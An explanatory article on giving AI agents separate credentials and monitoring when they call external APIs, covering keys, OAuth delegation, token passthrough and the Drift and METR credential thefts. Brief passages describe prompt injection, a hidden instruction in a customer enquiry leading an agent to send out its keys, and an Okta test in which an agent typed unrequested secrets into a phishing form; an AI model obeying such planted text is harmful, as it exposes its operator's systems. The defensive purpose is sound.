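# Separate outbound identities and monitoring for AI agents that call external APIs

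## How does an outside service know which agent is calling?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action and other software carries it out. Unlike a chatbot that only returns text, an agent can look up a customer, refund an order or pay a bill. Most of these actions happen on computers that belong to somebody else, so the agent has to call them through an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that a program accepts from other programs over a network. An external service is a system that another organisation runs and that the agent calls in this way. Examples include customer databases, payment companies, mail systems and the firms that supply language models.

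A service has to establish who sent a call before acting on it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which publishes login standards, applies the same principles of authentication (who is the caller?) and authorisation (what may the caller do?) to agents as to other client applications. The author of an ordinary script fixes its calls in advance, so an engineer who finds a strange log entry can read the script to see whether it could have made that call. An agent, however, chooses its calls at run time from plain-language instructions, and the same instructions may lead to different calls on different days. The source code is therefore much less informative, and the engineer relies more on what the log records about the caller.

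An agent's outbound identity is everything an external service uses to recognise it: the credential the agent presents, its account name, the network address it calls from, and its signature, if there is one.

### From the model's output to the log entry

Suppose a customer tells a firm's support agent that a parcel never arrived. The agent program sends the message to the model with a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* includes account lookups and refunds for lost orders among its examples of such tools. The model replies with structured text that gives the name of the refund tool, an order number and an amount. The model never executes the call itself, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains for the Claude models. The firm's own code reads the structured text, builds a network request, attaches a credential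 and sends the request to the payment service. The code then passes the service's response to the model, which produces either another tool call or a final reply to the customer.

The firm's code puts the identity on the call, so the model doesn't need to see the secret. Some designs leave this step to a separate program called a credential broker. For a few tools, however, such as web search and web fetching, Anthropic's servers run the operation, so the external site receives a call from Anthropic's machines rather than the firm's.

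What arrives at the payment service looks roughly like this:

```
POST /refunds HTTP/1.1
Host: api.payments.example
Authorization: Bearer sk_51c...7Q2F
User-Agent: python-requests/2.32

order=88213&amount=480.00
```

The service uses the string on the Authorization line to find the account it belongs to, checks that the account may issue refunds, issues the refund and writes a log entry. The request doesn't identify the model or include the customer's complaint or the agent's reasoning unless the firm has added them.

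Real logs follow the same pattern. *Understanding CloudTrail events*, part of the documentation for Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, gives a sample record with the user name (Mary_Major), her access key's identifier, the action, the time, the source IP address, and a user-agent string with the program's name and version. The record also has a field for the type of identity that made the call and, according to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*, for how the caller obtained a temporary credential. Salesforce, whose software holds many firms' customer records, logs the client's IP address, an identifier for the connected application, and a client name.

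These items deserve very different amounts of trust. The client name at Salesforce is an optional parameter that callers may supply, so it doesn't prove who they are. API Evangelist, a site that catalogues APIs, points out that the caller also chooses the user-agent text. Anyone can change it with a line of code or copy another program's text exactly. Web Bot Auth, a project to replace this self-declared text with proof of identity, is at an early stage.

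A source address is harder to fake, because the service sends its replies there and a caller using a false address would never complete the connection. But the address does little to identify which program made the call. Agents on the same servers usually share one egress address, the public IP address from which their calls leave the network, and an intruder on those servers shares it too.

The remaining way to identify the agent is by its credential. After checking the credential, the service normally takes the account name in the log from its own records, so a caller cannot change the name at will. But the name is only as reliable as the secret behind it, and most such secrets are strings of characters that anyone who reads them can copy.

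### Keys, accounts and tokens

An API key is a fixed string that a service issues to a customer, whose programs send it with each call. It generally works until somebody cancels it. SC Media, an information security trade publication, traces the design to a setting where developers knew both the calling program and its target at deployment. A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. It has its own name and permissions, but the program still needs a key or token to access it.

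OAuth is the standard way to give a program access to an account on another service without sharing the password. *RFC 6749* (Hardt, 2012), an internet technical standard, gives the example of a woman who wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. She logs in at a server that the photo site trusts and approves the request, and the server issues the printing service an access token. The token is a string that represents her permission. It expires after a limited time and allows only the actions listed in its scope.

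The issuing server may also provide a refresh token, which the client never sends to the photo site and uses only to obtain new access tokens. The sample access token in the companion standard, *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), expires after 3,600 seconds, so someone who steals only that token can use it for an hour at most. A thief who has the refresh token and whatever credentials the client uses to authenticate to the issuing server can keep obtaining new access tokens.

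Jones and Hardt also define a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use in any way that any other holder can, without proving that they hold a cryptographic key. API keys are older than this terminology and fall outside the OAuth definition, but an ordinary key sent as a plain string works the same way. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a paper that proposes keeping agents' keys in hardware, describes what agents typically get today as "ambient, exportable, broadly scoped bearer secrets". Ambient means that the program can reach the secret at all times, and exportable means that someone can copy it out. The paper is proposing a replacement, so its wording is likely to be strong, but a firm can check its own systems for each of these properties.

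### Two meanings of impersonation

*RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), a standard for exchanging one token for another, defines a technical sense of "impersonation" in section 1.1 and contrasts it with delegation. In its example, a server A needs to call a service C on behalf of a user B. Under impersonation, A gets a token that identifies B. Within the rights that the token covers, A is then "indistinguishable from B", so C cannot tell that A is calling. Other parts of the identity system, such as the server that issued the token, may know, but the standard does not require it. The issuer can also limit impersonation in scope or time, or to a single use.

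Under delegation, A keeps its own identity, and C can tell that A is acting for B. The issuer usually identifies both parties in one token. Jones and colleagues mention but set aside a simpler case, in which a party acts on its own behalf and is neither impersonating nor delegated. An agent that compiles a nightly report at nobody's particular request may well fit this case.

In the standard, impersonation is a feature that a site may choose if its policy allows, and no attacker is involved. Security writers mostly use the word differently. Zitadel's *How AI Agents Get Impersonated (and How to Stop It)*, a post by a vendor of login software, notes the difference but mostly uses "impersonation" for any case in which an identity is stolen, spoofed, borrowed or used beyond its proper limits.

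Zitadel describes an ordinary case in which the two senses of impersonation overlap. An employee sets up an agent in a hurry and pastes a personal access token into its settings. Nobody stole the token or chose impersonation as a policy, but the service now records the employee as the author of everything the agent does. Zitadel sells a relevant product, but its point follows directly from the standard's definition. South also objects that services often cannot tell an agent's actions from the user's own, and argues that delegation should replace this practice.

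The feature, the shortcut and the theft all look the same from the receiving end, so a useful definition starts there. Impersonation is acting so that only someone else's identity is visible to the receiving system, whether an administrator arranged it, an employee drifted into it or a thief caused it. It covers an agent that passes as a person, an agent that passes as another agent, and an outsider who passes as either. Delegation is acting for someone while both that person and the acting agent stay visible to the receiving system. This definition of impersonation is narrower than Zitadel's in one respect. It excludes an agent that somebody tricks into misusing its own credential, however much harm the agent does, because it is still visible as itself.

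In cross-system impersonation, someone gains a credential, or a position of trust, in one system and uses it to pass as its owner in another. For example, an intruder might break into the chat software that a support agent runs on, find the agent's token for the customer database, and present it to the database. The intruder doesn't need to break into the database itself, because the token is genuine. The database accepts it and records the support agent as the caller in its log.

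### One firm, three agents

A firm might run three agents. The support agent answers customers, reads their records in a customer database and issues refunds through a payment service. The invoice agent checks bills against the same database and pays suppliers through the same payment service. The research agent reads sales history in the database and totals at the payment service to write reports, and never needs to move money. All three send their text to one model provider, which is also an external service with its own keys.

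The quick way to set this up is to obtain one key from each service and copy it into the settings of all three agents. Each key is then a shared credential. This is common practice, if the available figures are right: Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, cite an outside source according to which 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as independent identities. When a refund goes through, the payment service writes a line such as this (the values are invented, the fields are of the kind that AWS and Salesforce record):

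```
14:02:11 refund.create 480.00 account=firm-main key=..7Q2F ip=203.0.113.20 ua=python-requests/2.32
```

The support agent probably issued the refund, since refunds are its job, but nobody can be sure from this line alone. The invoice agent and the research agent hold the same key, call from the same address and use the same programming library, and so might an employee with access to the settings file. The firm may be able to work out who issued the refund from its own records, if it keeps good ones.

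Now give each agent its own account and key at the payment service, with permissions to match:

```
14:02:11 refund.create 480.00  account=support-agent  key=..K81M ip=203.0.113.20 result=ok
14:02:40 payout.create 1900.00 account=invoice-agent  key=..T3WD ip=203.0.113.20 result=ok
14:03:05 refund.create 480.00  account=research-agent key=..B60R ip=203.0.113.20 result=insufficient_scope
```

The address is still the same on every line, so only the account and key distinguish the callers. The last line would be worth a telephone call, because either the research agent is doing something it shouldn't or somebody else has its key. With the shared key, the same request would have gone through as an ordinary refund.

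A separate identity is meant to give the firm attribution, limited permissions, and the power to revoke one agent's access without stopping the others.

Attribution means tracing a call to one agent. It does not require a theory of what an agent is, which helps because all three agents here may run on the same model, and Otsuka and colleagues observe that two deployments of the same model weights have the same identity at the model level. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, notes that an observer of a bank transfer can check which key signed the order without deciding whether "the same" agent persists from one moment to the next. However, the log identifies only the key. If someone else made the call with a copy of the support agent's key, the first line above records the correct key but attributes the call to the wrong agent. The log also does not identify the person the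 agent acted for. SC Media contrasts an entry that gives only a service account and an API with one that gives the agent, the person it acted for, the operation and the account it touched. Separate keys supply the agent's name in such an entry, but the person's name has to come from delegation.

Identifying an agent is separate from limiting its permissions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes the binding of identities, which establishes who acts for whom, from the limits on the authority that an agent receives. A firm could create three accounts and give each one full rights. Its log would then show which agent made each call, but the firm would be just as exposed. If the agents share a key, the firm cannot set separate limits, because the key has to allow everything that any of the three needs. Anyone who takes the key from the research agent can therefore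 pay out money.

The case for separate revocation is older than AI agents. Hardt gives it as one of the reasons for OAuth, because a person who has shared one password with several applications cannot shut out one without shutting out all of them. *How to Count AIs* gives an office example in which Clara's laptop is stolen and the IT department cancels her access token while her colleagues keep working. The same problem arises if someone at the firm with three agents suspects that the research agent's key has leaked. If the agents share a key, the person on duty must either leave a possibly stolen key active or halt refunds and supplier payments until every agent has a new one. If each agent has its own key, the person can revoke the research agent's key, and only its reports are delayed.

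## How does one system come to pass as another?

Revoking a key only helps if someone notices that the wrong party is using it. The external service can't easily notice, because it acts on any request whose credential, and sometimes address, matches its records. The wrong caller can pass that check in six main ways. Some begin with a theft, but others need no attacker because the firm's own setup gives one program the identity of another program or of a person.

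### A stolen key used from elsewhere

Suppose the support agent has its own key at the payment service, with permission to issue refunds. While an engineer is tracing a fault, the agent's program writes its complete network requests to a log file, including the key. Somebody who can read that file copies the key and requests a refund from a computer outside the firm. The payment service finds that the key is genuine and allows refunds, so it pays (the values are again invented):

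```
14:02:11 refund.create 480.00 account=support-agent key=..K81M ip=203.0.113.20 result=ok
14:09:37 refund.create 480.00 account=support-agent key=..K81M ip=198.51.100.7 result=ok
```

A request made with a stolen token differs from the agent's own requests only in the address it comes from, and a new address could also mean that the firm has moved the agent to another server. Such requests "appear legitimate" to the receiving service, according to *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), part of the specification for Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. Credential thefts have already affected METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and customers of Drift, a chat product.

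The theft works because nothing ties the key to the agent. *Agent Authenticator* lists such secrets among four classes of failure drawn from five incidents, and notes that other code on the agent's machine can also read them. A sender-constrained token would have been useless on the outside computer without the matching private key.

A short token lifetime also limits the damage. Zitadel points out that a token often outlives the task that needed it. If the support agent closes a case in four minutes using a token that lasts a day, a copy of the token remains usable for almost a full day afterward, and the service cannot distinguish that use from the agent's own work.

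### An agent working in a person's session

After someone logs in, a service usually accepts a temporary token in place of the password until the session ends. An analyst at the firm is logged in to the customer database on her laptop, and she starts the research agent there to prepare a sales report. The agent's program uses her session, and the database records this:

```
10:15:02 record.read   id=20417   account=l.moreau ip=203.0.113.20 result=ok
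10:15:03 record.export count=3000 account=l.moreau ip=203.0.113.20 result=ok
```

Perhaps she opened the record herself and the agent exported the other 3,000. The database has no way to record the difference.

Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse*, a vendor's survey of agents in its customers' systems, calls programs of this kind local agents. They run on an employee's computer with the employee's credentials and network access, and they made up 68.6% of the agents the company found. They are appealing largely because nobody has to request an account for them. Token Security says it is often effectively impossible to separate the agent's actions from the employee's without monitoring software on the computer itself. The company sells products for this problem, but the two log lines above support this claim, at least from the external service's side.

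The analyst cannot use the database's log to show that she didn't export the records, and an employee who did export them could blame the agent. *Agent Authenticator* adds that nothing in this arrangement ties an action to the person who authorised it, so even an entry with the right name doesn't establish that she approved the export. Because the arrangement lacks delegation, the agent also has every permission that she has, and the firm can't block the agent's access to the database without blocking hers.

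### One key for several agents

If all three agents have the same payment key in their settings, any of them can pass as any other by accident. A badly worded instruction might lead the research agent to issue a refund while compiling a report, and the payment service would log it under firm-main, just as it would a refund from the support agent.

The firm could have each agent add its own name to the request. That would help trace innocent mistakes, but a self-declared name doesn't prove identity.

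People can also share a key without anyone copying it. Token Security gives the example of a sales manager who builds a custom chatbot, connects it to Salesforce with an administrator's key and shares the chatbot with the sales department. Dozens of people then act through one powerful account, and they may not know which credential it uses. Of the chatbots Token Security found with access to company systems, 28.8% were open to everyone in the organisation. Agents that start other agents create a similar problem, because every sub-agent that runs under the parent's identity gets all of the parent's permissions.

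Separate credentials close this route. The *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* (2025) from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, calls for them even where agents do similar work. This is sensible because similar agents are the hardest to tell apart by their actions.

### A token that an intermediary forwards

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, lets agents and tools work together without custom code for each pairing. An MCP server is a program that stands between the agent and an external service. It offers the agent a list of tools and turns each tool call into a request to the service. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* reports that one public directory grew from 714 MCP servers in January 2025 to 16,098 that July. An MCP server often holds or handles credentials because one of its core functions is handling login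 to the systems behind it.

Suppose the support agent reaches the customer database through an MCP server. A sound design uses two tokens. The agent presents a token made out for the MCP server, and the MCP server presents a different token, which it has obtained for itself, to the database. In token passthrough, the agent instead sends a token made out for the database, and the MCP server forwards it unchanged:

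```
11:20:44 record.read id=20417 account=support-agent ip=203.0.113.45 result=ok
```

The call comes from the MCP server's address but uses the support agent's account. If a fault or an intruder in the MCP server makes more calls with the same token, those will also appear under the agent's name. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how the log loses the true sender in this way. It also warns that someone with a stolen token can use such a server as a relay. The thief's calls then reach the database from the firm's own address, without the outside address that was previously the only visible clue.

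The missing control is a check of the token's audience, meaning the service the issuer made it for. If no service checks the audience, an intruder who compromises one service can use the tokens it receives to access the others. The MCP specification forbids token passthrough, and GovTech tells organisations to reject servers that do it.

A server can follow the rule and still make its callers look alike. Model Context Protocol describes proxy servers that use one fixed client identifier with an outside service, whichever agent started the request. If all three of the firm's agents used such a proxy, the identifier would correctly identify the proxy as the service's client but would not show which agent had started a request.

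### Trust in a shared address

Suppose a firm's customer database lets listed addresses read records without a key, and the firm lists 203.0.113.20 under the support agent's name. The invoice agent, the research agent and a forgotten test script also call from that address, and an intruder on that server would too. The database logs all of them as support-agent because it derives the name from the address. To distinguish them, it needs proof of identity that another program cannot supply just by being on the same network.

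The problem is worse when an agent's calls come from a supplier's machines, as with the web fetching that Anthropic runs for Claude models. A site that allowed those addresses to let in the firm's research agent would presumably also let in other customers' agents.

An address list is still useful as a second condition on top of a key. It would have blocked the refund from 198.51.100.7, but not a thief who was already on the firm's server or had found an MCP server that would relay the token. There is little published guidance on this route. Model Context Protocol notes only that a service's trust in a caller may include "assumptions about origin or client behavior patterns" and that breaking them can cause unexpected problems.

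A similar weakness arises between agents when one accepts another's claimed identity. If a program poses as the support agent and asks the invoice agent to pay a customer, the payment service will log a genuine call from the invoice agent. The false identity appears only in the firm's internal messages. Zitadel notes that A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, standardises how an agent advertises the credentials it accepts but leaves each implementer to check who is calling and what that caller may request.

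### Credentials in the data an agent reads

The support agent can search the notes that staff attach to customer records. During an outage some months ago, an engineer pasted the invoice agent's payment key into one of those notes so that a colleague could test a transfer. An intruder who has only the support agent's database key now finds the payment key in the notes and uses it. The customer database and the payment service each record one step:

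```
database: 09:40:12 note.search            account=support-agent key=..D44C result=ok
payments: 09:52:30 payout.create 1900.00  account=invoice-agent key=..T3WD result=ok
```

Both entries look normal. Searching notes is part of the support agent's job, and the invoice agent makes payouts every day. The two companies don't see each other's logs, and even someone at the firm who had both logs would need a reason to connect a search with a payment twelve minutes later.

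The firm left a key in ordinary data, never replaced it after the outage, and let the support agent search every customer's notes when it needed only those of the customer it was serving. Giving the two agents separate keys did not prevent the incident.

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), from a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, traces about 28% of incidents entirely to sources outside code repositories, such as the chat service Slack and the work-tracking and document tools Jira and Confluence. These leaks were 13 percentage points more likely to count as critical than leaks found only in code. GitGuardian attributes this to people sharing secrets in messages and tickets when something urgent has broken and a colleague needs access at once.

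One system can also pass as another by getting that system's credentials from a service that gives them out on request. Model Context Protocol warns that a malicious MCP server can direct an agent's program to an internal address where a cloud platform supplies keys to the servers it hosts. It recommends blocking requests to such addresses.

### How far one theft reaches

The firm's three agents each use the customer database, the payment service and the model provider, which makes nine agent-service pairs. A pair is exposed if a thief can call that service with the access the firm gave that agent. The number of pairs one stolen key exposes is the number of agents that use the key multiplied by the number of services that accept it.

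| What the thief takes | Pairs exposed |
|---|---|
| One key that all three agents use at all three services | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| One key that all three agents use at one service | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| One key that one agent uses at all three services | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| One key for one agent at one service | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| A file that contains all nine separate keys | 9 |

A single key can open three companies' services only if all three accept a common login or the firm reaches them through one gateway. In the quick setup, the firm copies one key per service into every agent's settings. The theft of one of those keys falls in the second row. But the three keys sit in the same settings file and a thief rarely gets just one, so the loss is likely to be nine pairs in this setup too.

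The count treats all pairs as equal, though some allow more harm than others. In a guide to agent security for enterprises, OpenAI distinguishes an agent's reachable surface (the data, systems, actions and destinations open to it) from its effective blast radius (the harm still possible after security controls have taken effect). Counting pairs measures only the surface. With separate permissions, the research agent can use the payment service to see sales totals, while the invoice agent can use it to move money.

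Suppose, purely for illustration, that each key has a 5% chance of leaking in a year, independently of the others. With one key for all nine pairs, the firm can expect to lose 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 pairs a year. With a separate key for each pair, the expected loss is the same (9 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.45). The chance of at least one theft rises from 5% to about 37% (1 − 0.95⁹), but the chance of losing all nine pairs at once falls from 5% to practically nothing.

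That comparison understates the shared key's risk, because a key that three agents use is stored in three places. If the 5% applies to each agent's settings instead of each key, the probability that the shared key leaks is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, and the expected loss is about 1.28 pairs. If each agent's settings contain only its own three keys, a leak exposes three pairs and the expected loss is 3 × 0.05 × 3 = 0.45 pairs. Separate keys then reduce the expected loss by almost two thirds and make a total loss unlikely.

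This assumes that the firm stores the keys separately. If all nine are in one file, anyone who reads the file gets nine pairs, just as they would with a single key. The firm can still see in the logs which key the thief used where, but it has to replace all nine.

A firm can easily keep keys together without noticing. @IT, a Japanese technology news site, gives a hypothetical example of an agent whose developer puts the keys for a stock system, a customer database and a mail service in one settings file. A hidden instruction in a customer's enquiry then leads the agent to send out all three. Using separate files may not be enough. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, observes that MCP servers often run with the privileges of the user who hosts them, so a compromised agent can reach any credential that user can. If the firm runs all three agents under one user account on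 one server, a compromised agent could therefore reach the keys of the other two.

Okta, a login-software company, produced this kind of loss in a test described in *Phishing the agent* (2026). An agent found a form on a mock website that asked for an email address. It entered the address, along with a password, an API key and a GitHub personal access token that nobody had asked for. The agent was running on an "uncensored" model, so the test is weak evidence of how often ordinary agents would do this, but it shows that a single mistake can expose everything the agent can access.

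Data from a real attack supports this. GitGuardian analysed data from 6,943 machines compromised in the Shai-Hulud 2 attack and found 33,185 unique secrets. That is an average of about 4.8 per machine, or more if some secrets were on several machines. About 59% of the machines were automated build servers rather than personal computers. The average doesn't show how many of the secrets belonged to agents, but it suggests that assuming only one lost key per break-in is optimistic.

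### How common is the exposure?

The most widely repeated figures come from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a study by Astrix, which sells identity products. According to the study, 53% of MCP servers relied on static credentials, meaning API keys or personal access tokens that last a long time and are rarely replaced. Only 8.5% used OAuth, and 79% of API keys reached the server through environment variables, settings a program reads when it starts.

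Skverer's team collected 5,205 code repositories from GitHub, favouring the most-starred ones, and had a language model classify each from its README file, which gives instructions for users. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real MCP server, so the percentages are probably based on about 3,600 servers rather than the 5,200 in the headline. The model put another 26.4% in an "unknown" category, which Skverer takes as a sign that it had trouble recognising credential types. Among the servers whose type it recognised, about 86% used static credentials.

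The figures therefore describe the steps given to users in public projects' instructions, as interpreted by a language model, not how companies run their own agents. Other code running with the same access can read a static key in an environment variable, and a copied key keeps working, but storing a key this way is not itself a leak. A firm could follow those instructions and still give every agent a separate key.

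*Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), from the security research firm Trail of Bits, found the same practice some months earlier. Most MCP servers took their credentials from command-line arguments or environment variables, often through a configuration file. One reason is that many services don't support OAuth, which leaves an API key as the only option. *Agent Authenticator* and @IT repeat Astrix's figures without new measurements, so they don't independently confirm them.

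Token Security, which also sells identity products, reports that 51% of external actions by agentic chatbots used hard-coded credentials instead of OAuth. Agentic chatbots are chat assistants that users have connected to company systems. The figure has an advantage over README files because it comes from companies' actual use. However, Token Security doesn't give the dates or the number of customers or actions behind it, and its customers may well differ from other companies. By April, Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* (2026), an interview with the company's chief executive, had applied the figure to external actions by agents in general, although the original covers only chatbots. The company's findings on local and production agents don't include a matching percentage.

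In an independent academic study, *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined skills, which are downloadable packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. They searched the text and code of 17,022 skills, a random 10% sample of one marketplace, for signs of secrets. They then ran the suspicious skills in isolation with fake credentials, and three reviewers classified the results. Of the skills sampled, 520 (3.1%) leaked credentials. Of these, 83 were malicious and the rest leaked credentials through carelessness, including 107 with a secret written directly into the published code.

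About 0.6% of the sampled skills published a hard-coded secret, compared with Token Security's 51%. The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. Token Security counts a key in a chatbot's private settings as hard-coded, even though only people with access to those settings can take it. The 0.6% figure covers secrets in published skills, which anyone can download.

The most common fault, and one more specific to agents, was that the skill printed a credential in its debugging output. This accounted for 73.5% of the 1,371 issues that came from carelessness. Chen and colleagues explain that agent software captures such output and passes it to the model, so a user may be able to retrieve the credential by asking an ordinary question.

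*What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) used program analysis to check 10,655 MCP servers for paths by which sensitive data could reach a place such as a log file. It found such paths in 1,317 of them, or 12.4%, but did not test whether any data had actually leaked. The analysis covered personal information as well as tokens and keys, so the share for credentials alone may be lower.

GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub, and 2,117 of them (8.8%) still worked when tested. Of the working secrets, 19.2% were Google API keys, 14% were PostgreSQL connection strings, and about a third were keys for three web-search and web-reading services, according to the company's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026). A search key mostly lets a thief run up a bill, but a database connection string can give access to the data itself.

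Owners are slow to cancel leaked secrets. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. Deleting a secret from the code isn't enough, because other people may already have copies. Chen and colleagues found that secrets developers had removed from the original skills were still in more than 50 independent copies.

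## What happened when agents' tokens and keys were stolen?

Leaked secrets that still work years later are dangerous, but there is rarely a public record of who used them and what for. Three incidents from 2025 and 2026 are exceptions, because the organisations involved published detailed accounts. In August 2025, a thief used the tokens of a chat agent called Drift to copy customer records from a large number of companies. In March 2026, somebody obtained a model-provider key from an agent at METR and used it for three weeks. That month, attackers also put credential-stealing code into LiteLLM, a program that many agents use to reach language models.

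The affected parties wrote most of these accounts. They have the logs, so they are the best available sources on what the thieves did. They say much less about what would have prevented the thefts, so readers mostly have to infer that.

### Drift: the tokens of a chat agent

Drift, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, is a tool that companies put on their websites to chat with visitors. A company could connect Drift to its other systems, including Salesforce and Google Workspace (Google's mail and office service), and Drift stored an OAuth token or API key for each connection.

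Salesloft's *Trust Center*, which summarises an investigation by the security firm Mandiant, dates the intruder's first activity to 22 March 2025, long before anyone used the stolen tokens. Between March and June the intruder used Salesloft's GitHub account, where the company kept its code, to download material from several repositories, add a guest user and set up automated workflows. The intruder then entered the Amazon cloud environment that ran Drift and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections.

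Some of this path is still unclear. CyberScoop, a security news site, noted after the first findings came out that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account, and Salesloft's final summary doesn't explain it either. The summary mentions that the intruder took secrets from environment variables, and Salesloft replaced secrets it found in its own code. One of these secrets may have given the intruder access to the Amazon environment, but that is a guess.

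From 8 August to at least 18 August, the thief used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems, according to Google's threat researchers (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). The thief then searched the copies for passwords, access tokens for the data-storage service Snowflake, and Amazon access keys, which are easy to find because the long-term ones start with the letters AKIA. This was cross-system impersonation in several steps. Access to GitHub led to access to Amazon's cloud, and the tokens there let the thief pass as Drift in each customer's Salesforce system.

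Cloudflare (2025), a network and security company that used Drift, says hundreds of organisations were affected. The Hacker News (2025) counted 22 by September, but it included only companies that had confirmed they were affected, so the two figures are compatible.

Larsen and colleagues report that on 9 August the thief also used tokens from the "Drift Email" connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, all of which their owners had set up to work with Drift. The software company Elastic found that one of its mailboxes had been exposed, although the thief had not touched its Salesforce system. Salesloft had at first reassured customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce. Google's researchers corrected this on 28 August and told customers to treat every token that Drift held as possibly stolen.

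Cloudflare's own timeline shows what the theft looked like at a single company:

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 August, 11:51 | The intruder tests an API token belonging to a Cloudflare customer. It is invalid. |
| 12 August, 22:14 | The intruder logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system with Drift's credential and lists the types of record there. |
| 13 August, 19:33 | The intruder studies how Salesforce stores support cases and runs a first broad query on them. |
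| 14 August, 00:17 to 11:09 | The intruder counts accounts, contacts and users, and looks up the limits on API use. |
| 16 August, 19:28 | The intruder counts the support cases. |
| 17 August, 11:11:56 to 11:15:18 | The intruder copies the text of the cases in one bulk job, from a new address. |
| 17 August, 11:15:42 | The intruder deletes the job. |
| 20 August | Salesloft revokes Drift's connections to Salesforce for all customers. |
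| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare. |

The intruder looked around for about four and a half days, then completed the main export in less than three and a half minutes. Deleting the job removed the main record of it, but Cloudflare reconstructed the export from other logs. Google's researchers saw intruders delete jobs at other companies too, and found that the logs had survived there as well.

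Salesloft says it detected a security issue in Drift but does not say how. On 20 August it worked with Salesforce to revoke all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. Cloudflare did not yet know that its own data was involved, and it learned of the theft six days after the export.

Cloudflare then searched the stolen text for secrets, as the thief presumably had, and found 104 of its own API tokens. It had never asked customers to send secrets, but the tokens had ended up in support cases, like the payment key in the earlier example. Cloudflare replaced all 104 and saw no suspicious activity with any of them. Neither Cloudflare nor Google reports a case in which a secret from the stolen records was used to get into another system. The closest is the failed test of a token on 9 August, and Cloudflare doesn't know where that token came from.

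Larsen and colleagues list 20 addresses that the thief used. Eighteen are exit points of Tor, a network that hides where its users are, one belongs to the hosting company DigitalOcean, and one to Amazon's cloud. At Cloudflare the intruder used only the last two, so a search for Tor traffic alone would have missed the theft. The researchers also list four user-agent strings:

```
Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0
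Salesforce-CLI/1.0
python-requests/2.32.4
Python/3.11 aiohttp/3.12.15
```

The bottom two are the default names of common Python libraries, and any of the three agents at the example firm might send one of them. `Salesforce-CLI` is close to the name of Salesforce's own command-line tool. These strings help an investigator who already knows which account and days to examine, but searching for them alone would turn up a lot of legitimate traffic.

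Drift had its own recognisable identity in each customer's Salesforce system, which an agent on a shared key lacks. This didn't prevent the theft, because the thief had Drift's own token, but it made the search afterwards much easier. Google's researchers advise companies to look for unusual activity by the Drift connection user, which would be far less useful advice if Drift had shared an account with other programs. The tokens belonged to separate customers, but Drift kept them in one environment, so they were in the same position as nine separate keys in one file.

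Other controls might have made more difference, although none of the investigators says so outright. Salesloft states that genuine Drift traffic comes only from a known set of addresses, so a rule refusing Drift's tokens from any other address might have stopped the thief at some firms. Narrower permissions might also have limited the damage. At Cloudflare, the credential for a website chat tool let the thief list every type of record and copy the text of the support cases. Cloudflare doesn't say how much of this access Drift needed, but it now advises other companies to give such tools the minimum access.

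The intruder had reached the environment where Drift kept its tokens. Even if those tokens had been sender-constrained, the intruder could probably have copied any matching private keys stored there. The tokens would have been useless elsewhere only if Drift had kept the keys where they couldn't be copied.

### METR: a key that an agent revealed

In March 2026, a METR researcher was running agents on a personal server in Amazon's cloud. The web dashboard for managing them could be reached from the internet and was protected by a Google login. According to METR (2026), the dashboard was "vibe-coded", meaning an AI model had written most of the code from plain-language requests. A fault in it silently switched off the login, and for several days anyone who found the site could use it.

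METR suspects that the attacker found the dashboard by searching public lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested agents or language models. The attacker then asked one of the agents for its model-provider key and got it. The attacker also added a login key to the server, which would have preserved their access even if someone had fixed the dashboard.

Over three weeks, the attacker used the stolen key to run publicly available models. The credits used would have cost about $600,000, or nearly $29,000 a day, but the model's developer had given them to METR for free. METR and its security consultant, Calif, found no sign that the attacker had taken anything besides the key.

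METR gives three reasons for not noticing:

1. Its evaluations use huge amounts of model output anyway. They also produce many odd errors, including refusals for exceeding the provider's rate limit, and staff had got used to ignoring these.
2. The internal usage dashboard didn't show everyone the requests that the provider had refused for exceeding the limit.
3. METR wasn't paying for the credits, so no bill would ever have looked too high, and at the time there was no way to set a spending limit on this kind of key.

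Once staff realised the extra usage didn't belong to any evaluation, they traced it to the researcher's server. METR shut the server down, cancelled the researcher's access, replaced every credential on the machine, and told the model developer. It then tightened its rules on putting METR credentials on outside machines and began requiring a security review before researchers publish an app. It also cut down on false alarms, added spending alerts to keys "where possible", and set up monitoring for unusual use of API keys. More general changes included shorter credential lifetimes and narrower permissions.

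METR already kept keys for unreleased models, and for models without their usual safeguards, separate from keys for public models. This researcher had only public-model keys, so the theft was expensive but gave no access to confidential models. The separation wasn't perfect. In May, during a different attack, METR discovered that it had accidentally put some data from sensitive models into a database meant for less sensitive material, and that a bug had left this database open to outsiders. It believes the attackers never found the bug.

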